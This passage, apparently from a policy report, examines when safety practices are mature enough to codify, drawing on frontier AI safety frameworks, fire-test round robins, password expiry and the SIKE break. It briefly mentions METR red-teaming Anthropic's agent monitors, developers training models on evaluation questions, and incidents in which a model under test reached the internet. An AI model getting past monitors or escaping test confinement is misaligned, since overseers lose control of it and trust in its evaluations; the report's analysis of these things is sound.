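The survey came out before any developer had published a safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. By December 2025, twelve had been published. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, sorts their contents under nine headings. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Seven say that the company will try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

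METR prints the relevant passages side by side, which makes it possible to look beneath the headings. These are some of the thresholds that the companies had set for help with biological weapons, in most cases along with chemical and other weapons:

| Developer | Whom the model would help | What the developer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with basic technical training | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
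| Amazon | People who are not experts | Help in reliably producing and using a weapon, beyond what public research and existing tools offer |
| Microsoft ("High") | Experts, or people with medium skills | Meaningful help with a new threat for experts, or with a known one for the less skilled |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI |
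| xAI | No group named | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

The same model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, while Amazon's may rise whenever somebody releases a better public tool. xAI's figure measures how often a model gives restricted answers, so a highly capable model would meet xAI's limit if it reliably refused.

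METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but they vary as much. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept remaining risks. At Cohere, the chief scientist decides, and at Naver, the board or its risk management committee does. An assessor who counted headings would conclude that all the companies agree on accountability, although they disagree about whether anyone should be able to overrule management.

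Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the same twelve companies in more detail. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They then scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving vague promises, such as "we may consider", lower scores than firm ones. For each criterion, one researcher gave the first score and others reviewed it.

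Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores measure how far the frameworks are from an ideal borrowed from older industries, not how far the companies are from each other. The study's "peer ceiling" is more informative about agreement. It is the score a hypothetical company would get by copying the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion, and it came to 54%. If one company had led on every criterion, the ceiling would have been 34%, so the strong provisions are scattered across companies.

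They are most scattered in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, where the problem is a lack of proposed pass marks more than disagreement about them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller versions of their frameworks, but that these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

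### Comparing words with conduct

A framework describes what a company intends to do, so it is the same kind of evidence as the survey answers until somebody checks it against the company's behaviour. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, but they mention one such check: xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

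In the 2023 survey, the statement that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities scored an average of 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from the labs averaged 1.4 and the others 1.9, though the difference was not statistically significant. Later that year, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. By METR's count, eight of the twelve developers had a pause condition of this kind in December 2025.

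Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the new version as keeping what had worked and adding measures for transparency and accountability. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company removed the pause clause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Excluding Anthropic would reduce METR's count from eight to seven.

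In Delphi survey terms, this agreement was not stable between rounds. Anthropic cited what its competitors were doing and the absence of rules; it did not say that pausing was the wrong response to a dangerous model. Participants in the 2023 workshop had warned that a lab might give up profit for safety only if the others did too. A practice that companies drop for this reason is not established in practice, so it fails half of the Reichsgericht's test. But the same facts can strengthen the case for binding everyone, because a common rule would remove the disadvantage of going first.

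### When agreement proves little

The field is so small that one company can decide the result. Nine out of twelve is exactly 75%, and eight would miss that cut-off. The choice of companies matters even more. Stelling and colleagues list six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. If all eight count as practitioners, the share of developers with capability thresholds falls to nine out of twenty. An assessor should report the count and name the companies rather than give only a percentage, and should add individual engineers and outside testers to the sample because they far outnumber the companies.

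Companies also have an interest in the outcome and may endorse what they already do. Schuett and colleagues took some of their statements from the labs' current practices, which could be one reason lab staff agreed more, on average, than academics or people from civil society. On whether labs should notify a government before releasing a powerful model, lab staff averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5, though the groups were too small for that difference to be statistically significant. An assessor should still report each group separately, and give more weight to people who support a rule that would burden them.

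Agreement can also come from copying. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, traces the frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs and METR published a primer on the idea. Sixteen companies then promised at Seoul to write one, and four more joined later. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says it was informed by the "broader conversation" about such documents. This is a normal way for good practice to spread, and a company that tests an idea before adopting it adds evidence, but one that copies a heading because it promised to have a document adds very little. The laws are making this harder to judge. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so having one is better evidence that a developer is complying with the law than that it believes in the practice.

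Sincere, well-informed people can share a mistake, as did the engineers who believed that boilers burst because of exploding hydrogen. Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence. If *n* judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve companies are equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but the correlation is unlikely to be near zero for companies that hire from the same small pool and read the same papers.

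Independent replication, in which a team with no stake in the result repeats the practice from its written description, helps with this. More votes from the same circle do little. Assessors who did something similar with the frameworks themselves got different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, while other raters also counted things like published safety research, so assessors have not yet agreed on what to measure.

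Outsiders can also find faults that insiders have missed. In March 2026 METR reported that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. But outsiders usually have some tie to the companies they assess. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it free access to models. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third in the study's scores. Both organisations disclose these ties, and an assessor should record them next to the findings.

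Dissenters deserve a hearing even when they look self-interested. Cohere, which scored lowest, left nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework. It argued that studies of these dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lacked a clear threat model. This argument is about evidence, so other people can check it whatever Cohere's motives were. It deserves that check even though a committee chair could note the objection and move on, since one small developer is probably not an important part of the interests concerned.

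### Met, partly met or not met

The result should be a separate verdict for each part of the practice.

- **Met:** at least three-quarters of each important group accept the part in wording precise enough to follow, most of those who would have to follow it already do, and no important group maintains a substantial objection.
- **Partly met:** most practitioners accept the general idea, but they fill it in differently, do not yet act on it, or come mainly from one group.
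- **Not met:** an important group maintains a substantial objection, practitioners use versions that cannot all become the rule, or nobody has asked them.

The three-quarters is a convention borrowed from Delphi surveys, and an assessor may choose another figure if it is fixed in advance.

Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release partly meets this measure as a process step. Almost everyone in the 2023 survey supported it and most published frameworks provide for it, but several large developers have no published framework, and those with one test in different ways. Pausing development also partly meets the measure, though it has less support in practice than it had in 2025. The pass mark for help with biological weapons does not meet it, because OpenAI, Amazon and xAI are not measuring the same thing.

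## Testing whether results can be measured reliably

Suppose OpenAI, Amazon and xAI agreed on what to measure when they test a model for help with biological weapons. A shared pass mark would still be of little use if the same model scored 40 at one company and 60 at another. A test should be repeatable, meaning that a laboratory gets nearly the same result when it tests the same thing again, and reproducible, meaning that different laboratories agree with each other. It should also be valid, meaning that the result tracks the harm it is meant to represent.

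It makes sense to check them in that order because a laboratory that can't repeat its own results won't match another laboratory's, and results that scatter widely can't track anything closely. But results can agree well without being valid. Two boiler inspectors with good gauges will agree on the pressure at which a boiler starts to leak, but inspectors needed figures on explosions to find out whether a boiler that holds cold water at 150 pounds per square inch is safe with steam at 100.

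The usual guide to repeatability and reproducibility is ISO 5725-2, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (current edition 2025). It uses "precision" for how close results are to each other, and "trueness" for how close their long-run average is to a true or accepted value. Trueness is narrower than validity, because a laboratory could measure the length of a flame with perfect trueness and still learn little about whether a room would burn.

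### How an interlaboratory study works

In an interlaboratory study, or round robin, several laboratories test the same materials by the same written method. The procedure below is from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021), which is identical to the 2019 ISO text. The 2025 changes mainly corrected typing errors, made subscripts consistent and updated references.

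1. A panel of experts who know the method decides how many laboratories, materials and repeat measurements the study needs. At least one member should know statistics. The panel also appoints an executive officer from one laboratory to run the study.
2. The executive officer recruits the laboratories. A "laboratory" here means a combination of operator, equipment and site, so one site with two separate crews and sets of equipment can count as two. The operators should be the people who normally do this work, because the study is meant to show how the method performs in routine use.
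3. The officer has samples prepared from several batches, each with a different level of the property in question, and sends every laboratory samples from every batch.
4. Each laboratory measures each level the same number of times under repeatability conditions: one operator, the same equipment, a short interval and no recalibration in between, unless the method itself calls for it. Operators must treat each repeat as if it were a new material. If the panel fears that they will remember earlier results, it can consider coding the samples so that they don't know which ones match. A supervisor watches but does not measure.
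5. The statistician looks for inconsistent or outlying results and then calculates the variances. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.)
6. The panel settles the final figures, and decides whether the written method needs improving and what to do about laboratories with outlying results.

The calculation treats each result *y* as a sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

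Here *m* is the general average for the material, *B* is the amount by which one laboratory's own average differs from it, and *e* is the random error in a single measurement. The spread of repeats inside the laboratories gives the within-laboratory variance, s_r². The spread of the laboratories' averages, after a correction for random error, gives the between-laboratory variance, s_L². Their sum is the reproducibility variance:

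s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

A study with few laboratories gives a poor estimate of how much results vary between laboratories, which matters in a field where only a handful of teams can do the test. If three laboratories take part, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of their averages runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With eleven, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

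The basic method is meant for procedures that are already standardised and in regular use, and that give a single value on a continuous scale. However, the Bureau of Indian Standards' text also allows it for a preliminary estimate when a procedure has not reached that stage, so a committee can ask for a study before it writes the standard.

### What the spread does to a pass mark

In this invented example, a test gives each system a danger score from 0 to 100, and a score below 50 passes. An interlaboratory study finds a standard deviation of 3 points within laboratories and 8 points between them. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5 points.

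If two laboratories each test the same system once, the standard deviation of the difference between their results is √2 times the 8.5 points for a single result. For normally distributed errors, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, which is about 24 points (1.96 × √2 × 8.5). Measurement variation alone could therefore lead one laboratory to report 41 and the other 64, without either making a mistake.

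The chance of passing depends on how far the system's average, taken over all possible laboratories, is from the mark:

| Average score of the system | Chance of passing on one result |
|---|---|
| 35 | 96% |
| 40 | 88% |
| 45 | 72% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 55 | 28% |
| 60 | 12% |
| 65 | 4% |

More than a quarter of the systems that average 55 would pass, and the same share of those that average 45 would fail. The first edition of ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1981) warned that a difference between a test result and a value in a contract does not establish a true deviation from the specification if the difference is within the range of random error.

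If a regulator lowered the mark to 36, so that at most one in twenty systems averaging exactly 50 would pass, a system averaging 40, which is acceptable, would fail about two times in three. Repeating the test in the same laboratory hardly helps, because every repeat contains that laboratory's own bias. The average of ten runs there still has a standard deviation of 8.1, while the average of single runs in four laboratories has one of 4.3. When most of the spread is between laboratories, money is better spent on using a second laboratory, or on finding out why laboratories differ, than on more runs in the same one.

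### A fire test that misled

By the early 1970s, practically all the limits in American building codes on the flammability of interior walls, ceilings and other finishes relied on one test, ASTM E 84, from the American Society for Testing and Materials. The tester fixes a specimen to the roof of a 25-foot tunnel, lights two gas burners at one end, and watches through windows how far the flame spreads in ten minutes. The test rates flame spread on a scale where asbestos-cement board is 0 and red oak flooring is 100.

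Lee and Huggett (1973), in *Interlaboratory Evaluation of the Tunnel Test (ASTM E 84)*, explain that nobody had seriously questioned the method while only two or three laboratories used it, and only on traditional materials. Then more laboratories built tunnels, manufacturers introduced plastics and other synthetics, and inconsistent results began to appear. The standard did not state the expected precision or how many tests to run.

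The National Bureau of Standards, where Lee and Huggett worked, organised a round robin with eleven laboratories and nine materials, including four carpets. At a planning meeting, someone suggested adding calibration steps that were not in the standard. Others objected that the purpose was to evaluate the test as laboratories actually ran it, and the final procedure largely followed their view. One exception was that the Bureau mounted all the carpets itself. The method did not specify how to mount them, so ordinary results may have varied even more.

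The standard deviation between laboratories for flame spread was 7 to 29% of the average for carpets and 18 to 43% for the other materials. It was 34 to 85% for smoke and 22 to 117% for the heat that the material itself contributed. Building codes sorted materials into broad classes by flame spread, with ratings up to 25 in Class A, 26 to 75 in Class B and 76 to 200 in Class C. If a material averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 30%, about four laboratories in ten would put it in Class C instead of Class B.

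Lee and Huggett could not say for certain what caused the variation, but the tunnels differed in many ways. Only three laboratories had the type of window described in the standard. Many of the others placed bricks in the tunnel to restore the turbulence that their flush windows had removed, with no rule for where to put them. The smoke meters were between 3.5 and 40 feet beyond the end of the tunnel.

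Better drawings and calibration could have fixed much of this, but not the problem Parker (1983) described in *An Assessment of Correlations Between Laboratory and Full Scale Experiments*, after comparing tunnel ratings with four series of fires in full-sized rooms. The ratings ranked conventional materials reasonably well. But two rigid plastic foams rated 22 and 23, in the best class, engulfed an 8-by-12-foot room in 80 and 100 seconds, much faster than plywood rated 178. Another foam, rated 30, took 18 seconds in a different room with a gas burner. The problem also extended to plywood treated with fire retardant, which was rated 25, yet the temperature at the top of the doorway reached 715°C.

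The formula was partly at fault because it depended on how far the flame went and for how long, but not directly on its speed. A flame that took the full ten minutes to reach the end of the tunnel got a rating of 50, and so did one that covered half the distance in a few seconds and stopped. Testers could see the flame shoot along the foams, but the rating did not reflect that speed.

Parker also had a hypothesis about why the flame stopped in the tunnel but not in a room. Let *q* be the heat that each square metre of burning surface gives off, and *f* the area of flame that each kilowatt of heat produces, about 0.022 square metres. If the burner alone makes a flame of area *A* and *fq* is less than 1, the flame on the specimen grows to *A* / (1 − *fq*) and stops. One of the foams gave off about 23 kilowatts per square metre, so *fq* was 0.51 and the flame only doubled in size. In a burning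 room, more heat falls on the surface and *q* rises. Once *q* passes about 45 kilowatts per square metre, *fq* exceeds 1 and the flame keeps spreading. In a Canadian experiment consistent with this hypothesis, researchers laid aluminium foil on the tunnel floor to reflect heat back onto a foam, and the average flame distance rose from 6 feet to 8.

Canada adopted another formula for foams, which divides the distance the flame travels by the time it takes to get there. This formula predicted room fires better than the old one, though still not well, but it was less repeatable. In the first two of three runs on one foam, the flame crept over its last stretch, which made those ratings misleadingly low.

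Parker concluded that the tunnel was useful for conventional materials but "should not be used to evaluate innovative materials" without documented fire experience. Regulators already knew of the danger, and *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (Building Official and Code Administrator, 1974) covered Federal Trade Commission consent orders that called for a hazard alert to users of the products. The tunnel test nevertheless remained in use. Hoff (2013) describes codes across the United States that required foam plastics to meet a minimum tunnel rating, and ICC NTA's *Surface Burning Characteristics of Building Materials* lists the test among current requirements for walls and ceilings but notes that it omits some factors in a real fire.

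### Building validity in from the start

When European regulators needed a common fire test in the 1990s, they first chose the real event it should represent, a full-scale fire in the corner of a room. *The Single Burning Item (SBI) test method* (van Mierlo and Sette, 2005) states that the main aim was for the new test to rank products in nearly the same order as that fire would. The developers also had to show that the test was repeatable and reproducible.

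For the first round robin, in 1997, organisers asked 20 laboratories to test 30 products three times each, and 15 finished on schedule. Researchers burned the same 30 products in the full-scale room. Messerschmidt describes four clear groups, based on how long the products took to cause flashover, when the whole room ignites: under 2 minutes, 2 to 10 minutes, 10 to 20 minutes, or never. The committee of member states accepted the test that December on condition that the developers improved it.

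In a second round robin, reported in 2005, repeatability was 11 to 20% of the average and reproducibility was 21 to 34%, excluding very low values. Despite the improvements, precision was generally no better than in 1997. Many laboratories took much longer than expected to meet the calibration requirements, and observers differed widely in what they reported seeing. By then countries had written the test into their regulations.

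A spread of that size would be too large for fine distinctions, but the European classes are broad. The limits for how fast a fire grows are 120, 250 and 750 watts per second, each at least double the one before, so most laboratories will put a product from the middle of a class in the same class. Laboratories may disagree on the class of a product near a limit. An assessor therefore can't judge whether a spread is good or bad until somebody proposes a pass mark.

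### When a measure becomes a target

A measure that is sound when a committee adopts it can become unreliable once the rule takes effect, because manufacturers then need a good result to sell their products. They look for the cheapest way to improve the number, which may not make the product safer. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Companies can sometimes get a passing result without changing the product. In the invented example, a system that averages 55 has a 28% chance of passing at any one laboratory. If its maker sends it to four laboratories and submits only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 73%. A rule can prevent this by requiring companies to register tests in advance and report every result.

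A manufacturer may also be able to choose which version of a product it relies on for test results. Arconic made the cladding panels on Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. Its French arm tested the material against new European standards in 2004, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two the cladding products*. Panels bent into "cassettes" to hang on rails burned ten times as quickly and gave off seven times as much heat as panels riveted flat. The company neither commissioned further tests nor withdrew the product. A buyer who saw only the result for riveted panels could not have known how the same material would burn in cassettes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry considered it essential to test products by appropriate methods and to support claims about them with reliable information on the results.

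The most direct way to game a test is to fit the product to it. A student who has seen the exam paper can learn those answers and nothing else, and a developer can train an AI model on the questions of a published evaluation. An assessor can make this harder by publishing some examples, keeping the rest secret and drawing a new selection each time. If a system does much better on the published items than on equally hard secret ones, the gap is a rough measure of how much of its score comes from preparation. For physical products, an inspector can buy the sample from a shop instead of accepting one from the factory. Outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good, so a body independent of both the assessor and the developer should review them. Secret items also leak with use and need replacing.

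Even an honest industry needs to revalidate its tests periodically, because products and laboratories change. The National Bureau of Standards took part in two studies of a newer test for floor coverings, in which 14 laboratories each tested 18 carpet materials. Results varied by about 20% within laboratories and 35% between them. Its successor, NIST, later studied a revised version of the test and found variation of 2 to 20% within laboratories and 4 to 25% between them. NIST also traced a large variation in two products to unevenness in the carpet itself, which changing the test would not fix. European laboratories still compare results in this way. The *Round Robin Summary report* (2020) from their association, EGOLF, applies the ISO 5725 calculations to fire tests of doors.

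Van Mierlo and Sette point out that round robins are slow and expensive, and that they cover only a few products, which are assumed to be representative. Round robins also check whether laboratories agree, but not whether the test is valid, which requires repeating the room fire tests. Repeating both kinds of check at a fixed interval is a reasonable minimum, but a new kind of product should prompt a check immediately. The tunnel test began giving misleading results when plastics arrived, even though the tunnel itself had not changed.

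Somebody must also have a duty to act on the findings. In 2001 Britain's Building Research Establishment tested a cladding system with the same kind of plastic-cored panel that builders later used on Grenfell Tower. Inside Housing's *Government failed to warn of ACM cladding dangers despite 2001 test* reports flames 20 metres high after five minutes. Yet the material had the rating that official guidance set for external walls. The government issued no warning and did not amend the guidance to ban the material.

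### Do process standards need a measure?

Many safety rules require specific actions instead of results. They may require a company to hold a review before release, name a responsible executive or report incidents within a set time. A supporter of such rules might object that they contain no quantity to measure, so they don't need a test of whether results can be measured reliably.

Knowing whether the process works requires data on its results. Without figures on explosions, historians would not know that the inspections under the 1838 steamboat act achieved little. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, finds no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. It also repeats NIST's observation that few projects in the main ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI had focused on measurement, and that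 none dealt with the effects of deployed systems on society.

Lane proposes writing down in advance how a standard should lead to its intended result, taking measurements before it comes into use, and comparing those it affects with a similar group it does not affect. A full evaluation can be expensive, so Lane would begin with a feasibility study. A comparison group is hard to find when an industry has only a dozen companies and all of them must follow the rule. Langlois and colleagues could use the earlier trend in steamboat explosions instead, but that works only if accidents are frequent enough to show a trend.

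When a practice is meant to prevent rare disasters, an assessor can plant known faults and count how many the process catches. METR did something similar when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. If a review board approves a release file in which somebody has hidden a serious error, the company learns that the board can miss such errors, which the board's minutes would not show.

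Auditors' verdicts also need a reproducibility check, although the ISO formula does not fit pass-or-fail results. Suppose two auditors visit the same 100 companies and each fails ten, but only three companies fail both audits. The auditors agree on 86 companies, only slightly more than the 82 or so they would have agreed on by picking ten each at random. A requirement that different auditors cannot apply consistently is not ready to be made mandatory.

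### Judging the measurement

The assessor should judge the test method separately from the pass mark, because a test's results may be good enough to report but too variable to decide whether a particular case passes. The assessor should also decide how many wrong decisions would be tolerable before seeing the data.

- **Met:** several independent laboratories, using their ordinary staff, have measured the spread; few products would pass in one laboratory and fail in another; results have tracked the harm in realistic trials of the kinds of product that the rule will cover; and somebody has a duty to repeat these checks.
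- **Partly met:** laboratories know the spread, but it is wide compared with the gap between acceptable and unacceptable products, or the evidence of validity covers only some of those products.
- **Not met:** nobody has compared laboratories or checked the results against the harm, or realistic trials have shown that dangerous products can score well.

For a process standard, read "auditors" for "laboratories" and "companies" for "products".

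Good agreement between laboratories can't make up for poor validity. On the evidence Parker had, the tunnel test partly met this measure for conventional wall and ceiling materials but did not meet it for plastic foams. It would have failed for foams even if all eleven laboratories had given a foam the same rating.

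## Testing whether the threat model is stable

The tunnel test failed for plastic foams, which were new, but fire itself had not changed. Security rules have a further difficulty, because the people they are meant to stop can read them and adapt. Before anyone codifies a practice, an assessor should ask how long each part of its threat model, including the defence's assumptions, is likely to remain true.

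### Hazards and opponents

Corrosion and metal fatigue, in which cracks grow under repeated loading, can both ruin a boiler. Engineers sometimes misjudge these hazards, as they did with the tin in fusible plugs, and a new alloy or fuel can change how fast they cause damage. But the damage does not shift to the places inspectors skip, so what engineers learn from one boiler still applies to the next. This is part of the reason a pressure test from 1852 is still in use.

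Opponents adapt. In 2017 NIST allowed a login method in which a website displayed a code, sent the same code to the user's phone, and asked the user to confirm that the two matched. Attackers then bombarded users with requests until some approved one to make them stop. The equipment had worked as designed, but the method assumed that people would compare the codes before approving. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the same rules, no longer accepts the method and requires users to carry the code from one device to the other, which they can't do absent-mindedly.

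### Listing the assumptions

An assessor can write down a threat model by asking what must be true for the practice to achieve its purpose. Some answers concern the attacker's skill, money and access, and others concern the equipment. The people who have to follow the practice are easy to forget, but they matter because they look for the easiest way to comply.

Each assumption should have its own line, with the observation that would show it to be false and an estimate of how soon that could happen. Engineers can check some assumptions immediately. For example, a test of an AI model's hacking skills may rely on the assumption that the model cannot reach the internet, which was false in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Other assumptions become less reliable at a rate engineers can forecast, such as the assumption that a computer would take too long to guess a key. Others could fail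 any day because somebody has a new idea, and an assessor can give only a rough rate for these. If nobody can name an observation that would be evidence against an assumption, its wording is too vague to support a rule.

For the rule that people must change their passwords regularly, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | What would show it to be false | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A thief goes on using a stolen password quietly for months | Break-ins in which the thief does all the damage on the first day | Whenever quick theft pays better |
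| Guessing a password takes longer than the password lasts | A timed run of a guessing program on current hardware | Within years, as computers get faster |
| Knowing the old password does not help to find the new one | A comparison of people's successive passwords | At once |
| People can easily learn a new password | Interviews with the people who have to do it | At once |

The assessor should also mark any assumption that must hold for the practice to achieve anything. Here the third assumption is the most important, because changing a password doesn't lock out a thief who can work out the new one from the old one.

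### The password rule

*Password Usage* (1985), a National Bureau of Standards standard for US federal agencies, contains an early version of the rule. It limited a password's life to one year, and agencies were to choose the shortest practical lifetime that gave the protection they wanted at the least cost. The main worry was that someone might have stolen a password unnoticed. According to an appendix, changing a password reduces the continuing risk to zero if the new one is "totally independent of the old password". But the appendix called for systems to check only that the new password differed from the previous one, or from several previous ones in very sensitive applications. Guessing was also a worry. Cracking a password could take months on the computers of the time, so frequent changes seemed a reasonable way to replace passwords before attackers could crack them.

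NIST, the Bureau's successor, returned to passwords in 2004 with its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*. Press accounts later blamed this document for the expiry rule. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, reports that the guideline's Appendix A recommended a change every 90 days. The April 2006 version of that appendix does not recommend this, and the passwords in its worked examples last two years and ten years.

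The two-year example also shows how little expiry did against guessing through the login page. NIST estimated that an eight-character password chosen under its rules was as hard to guess as a random choice among 2³⁰ possibilities. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 1 in 2¹⁴ (16,384), a system could allow 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, wrong guesses over the password's life. If the system locks the account for a day after six wrong guesses, an attacker gets 6 × 365 = 2,190 guesses a year and would need almost thirty years to reach that limit. The lock therefore provided nearly all the protection.

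Bill Burr, who wrote the appendix, acknowledged in it that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose" and called the idea that passwords resemble ordinary English text a "big assumption". He told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he regretted much of what he had done. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he had looked for empirical data, found none, and was under pressure to finish.

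The rule spread anyway. A NIST catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *IA-5(1): Password-Based Authentication*, required organisations to set a maximum password lifetime but let them choose how long it was. The University of North Carolina chose three months, and its records allowed the first large test of the rule.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed university accounts, dating from 2004 to 2009. An earlier survey by Adams and Sasse had made them suspicious, because half of its 139 respondents said they linked their passwords through some common element. Zhang and colleagues first cracked as many passwords as they could, then wrote a program that took an old password and tried small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", starting with the changes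 that had worked most often on other accounts.

The program found a later password from an earlier one in 41% of accounts, and took under three seconds on average when it succeeded. An attacker can guess that fast with a copy of the scrambled password or a file encrypted with it. A login page may allow only a few tries, but the program still found the password for 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. Where people had already changed a password in this way, the success rate rose to 63%.

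These figures cover the 7,752 accounts for which the researchers had cracked a usable old password, so they may overstate the problem for people with strong passwords. But even if every other account had been safe, the vulnerable 41% would still make up about 31% of the whole collection. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier measurement of whether expiry worked, although the practice had been standard for more than 25 years.

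Official advice then changed. Under NIST's 2017 edition, systems should not require periodic password changes but must force a change if there is evidence of compromise. The edition largely followed British guidance from 2015, according to the security research blog Bentham's Gaze. Paul Grassi of NIST, quoted in Strom (2017), said a review of the research had found that expiry and composition rules "did little for security" and harmed the user's experience. In July 2025 Temoshok and colleagues made the advice a prohibition by changing "should not" to "shall not".

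Many organisations kept the old rule. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami Naeini et al., 2018) still described password expiry as common at universities and government organisations. Hickford (2024) wrote in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on the 2025 edition, that many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended expiry.

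*Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) traces password rules to past security concerns, and part of that threat model had become outdated. Computers had become faster, and criminals now often trick people into typing a password into a fake website, which works however complex the password is. But the assumption that new passwords would be independent of old ones was probably false from the start. Somebody could have tested it in 1985 with a few hundred pairs of passwords. An assessor should ask whether each assumption is true today before asking how long it will remain true.

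### SIKE

Researchers had tested SIKE much more thoroughly than anyone had tested password expiry. SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation), a candidate in NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition, lets two computers agree on a secret key over an insecure connection.

Each side chooses a secret isogeny, a kind of map from one elliptic curve to another, and publishes the curve it leads to. An eavesdropper sees the starting and published curves but has to find the map between them, which mathematicians believed to be extremely hard. Each side also publishes where its secret map sends certain points, so that the other side can complete the calculation. The threat model therefore included the assumption that these extra points would not help an eavesdropper much.

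David Jao and Luca De Feo had introduced SIDH, the method underlying SIKE, in 2011. The best general attack on an ordinary computer took about ⁴√*p* steps, where *p* is a large prime number that the designers choose. In the smallest proposed version of SIKE, *p* has 434 binary digits, so the attack would have needed roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) lists two more specialised attacks from those years, one on versions with unbalanced parameters and the other on systems that reused a key. Both exploited the extra points, but neither broke SIKE when it was used as its designers intended. In 2021 the cryptographer Craig Costello published "The case for SIKE: a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem".

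On 5 July 2022 SIKE advanced to the fourth round of the competition. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted a paper and a working program that recovered the secret key. The program broke the smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* identifies the processor as an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three stronger versions. The program also solved a practice problem for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. Castryck and Decru later cut the time for the smallest version to about ten minutes.

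The attack used the extra points and a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* describes a second team's independent discovery of such an attack, although one member of that team had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project. Within days, the security firm NCC Group rewrote the program in different software, as it explains in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*.

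SIKE was still only a candidate for standardization when it was broken, so the competition had served its purpose. The four methods NIST had already selected rest on different mathematics, and Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC* reports that the attack did not affect them. But anyone who judged SIKE's maturity in early July by its age and the number of rounds it had survived would have rated it highly.

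### What survival shows

A successful attack that anyone can rerun shows conclusively that a scheme is broken. Once other people could run the attack on SIKE and recover the key, no committee had to weigh opinions about its security. Survival is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the people who tried did not succeed with the ideas they had. The attack on SIKE used Kani's theorem, which had been in print for 25 years, 14 of them before SIDH existed, but nobody had published the connection between the theorem and SIDH.

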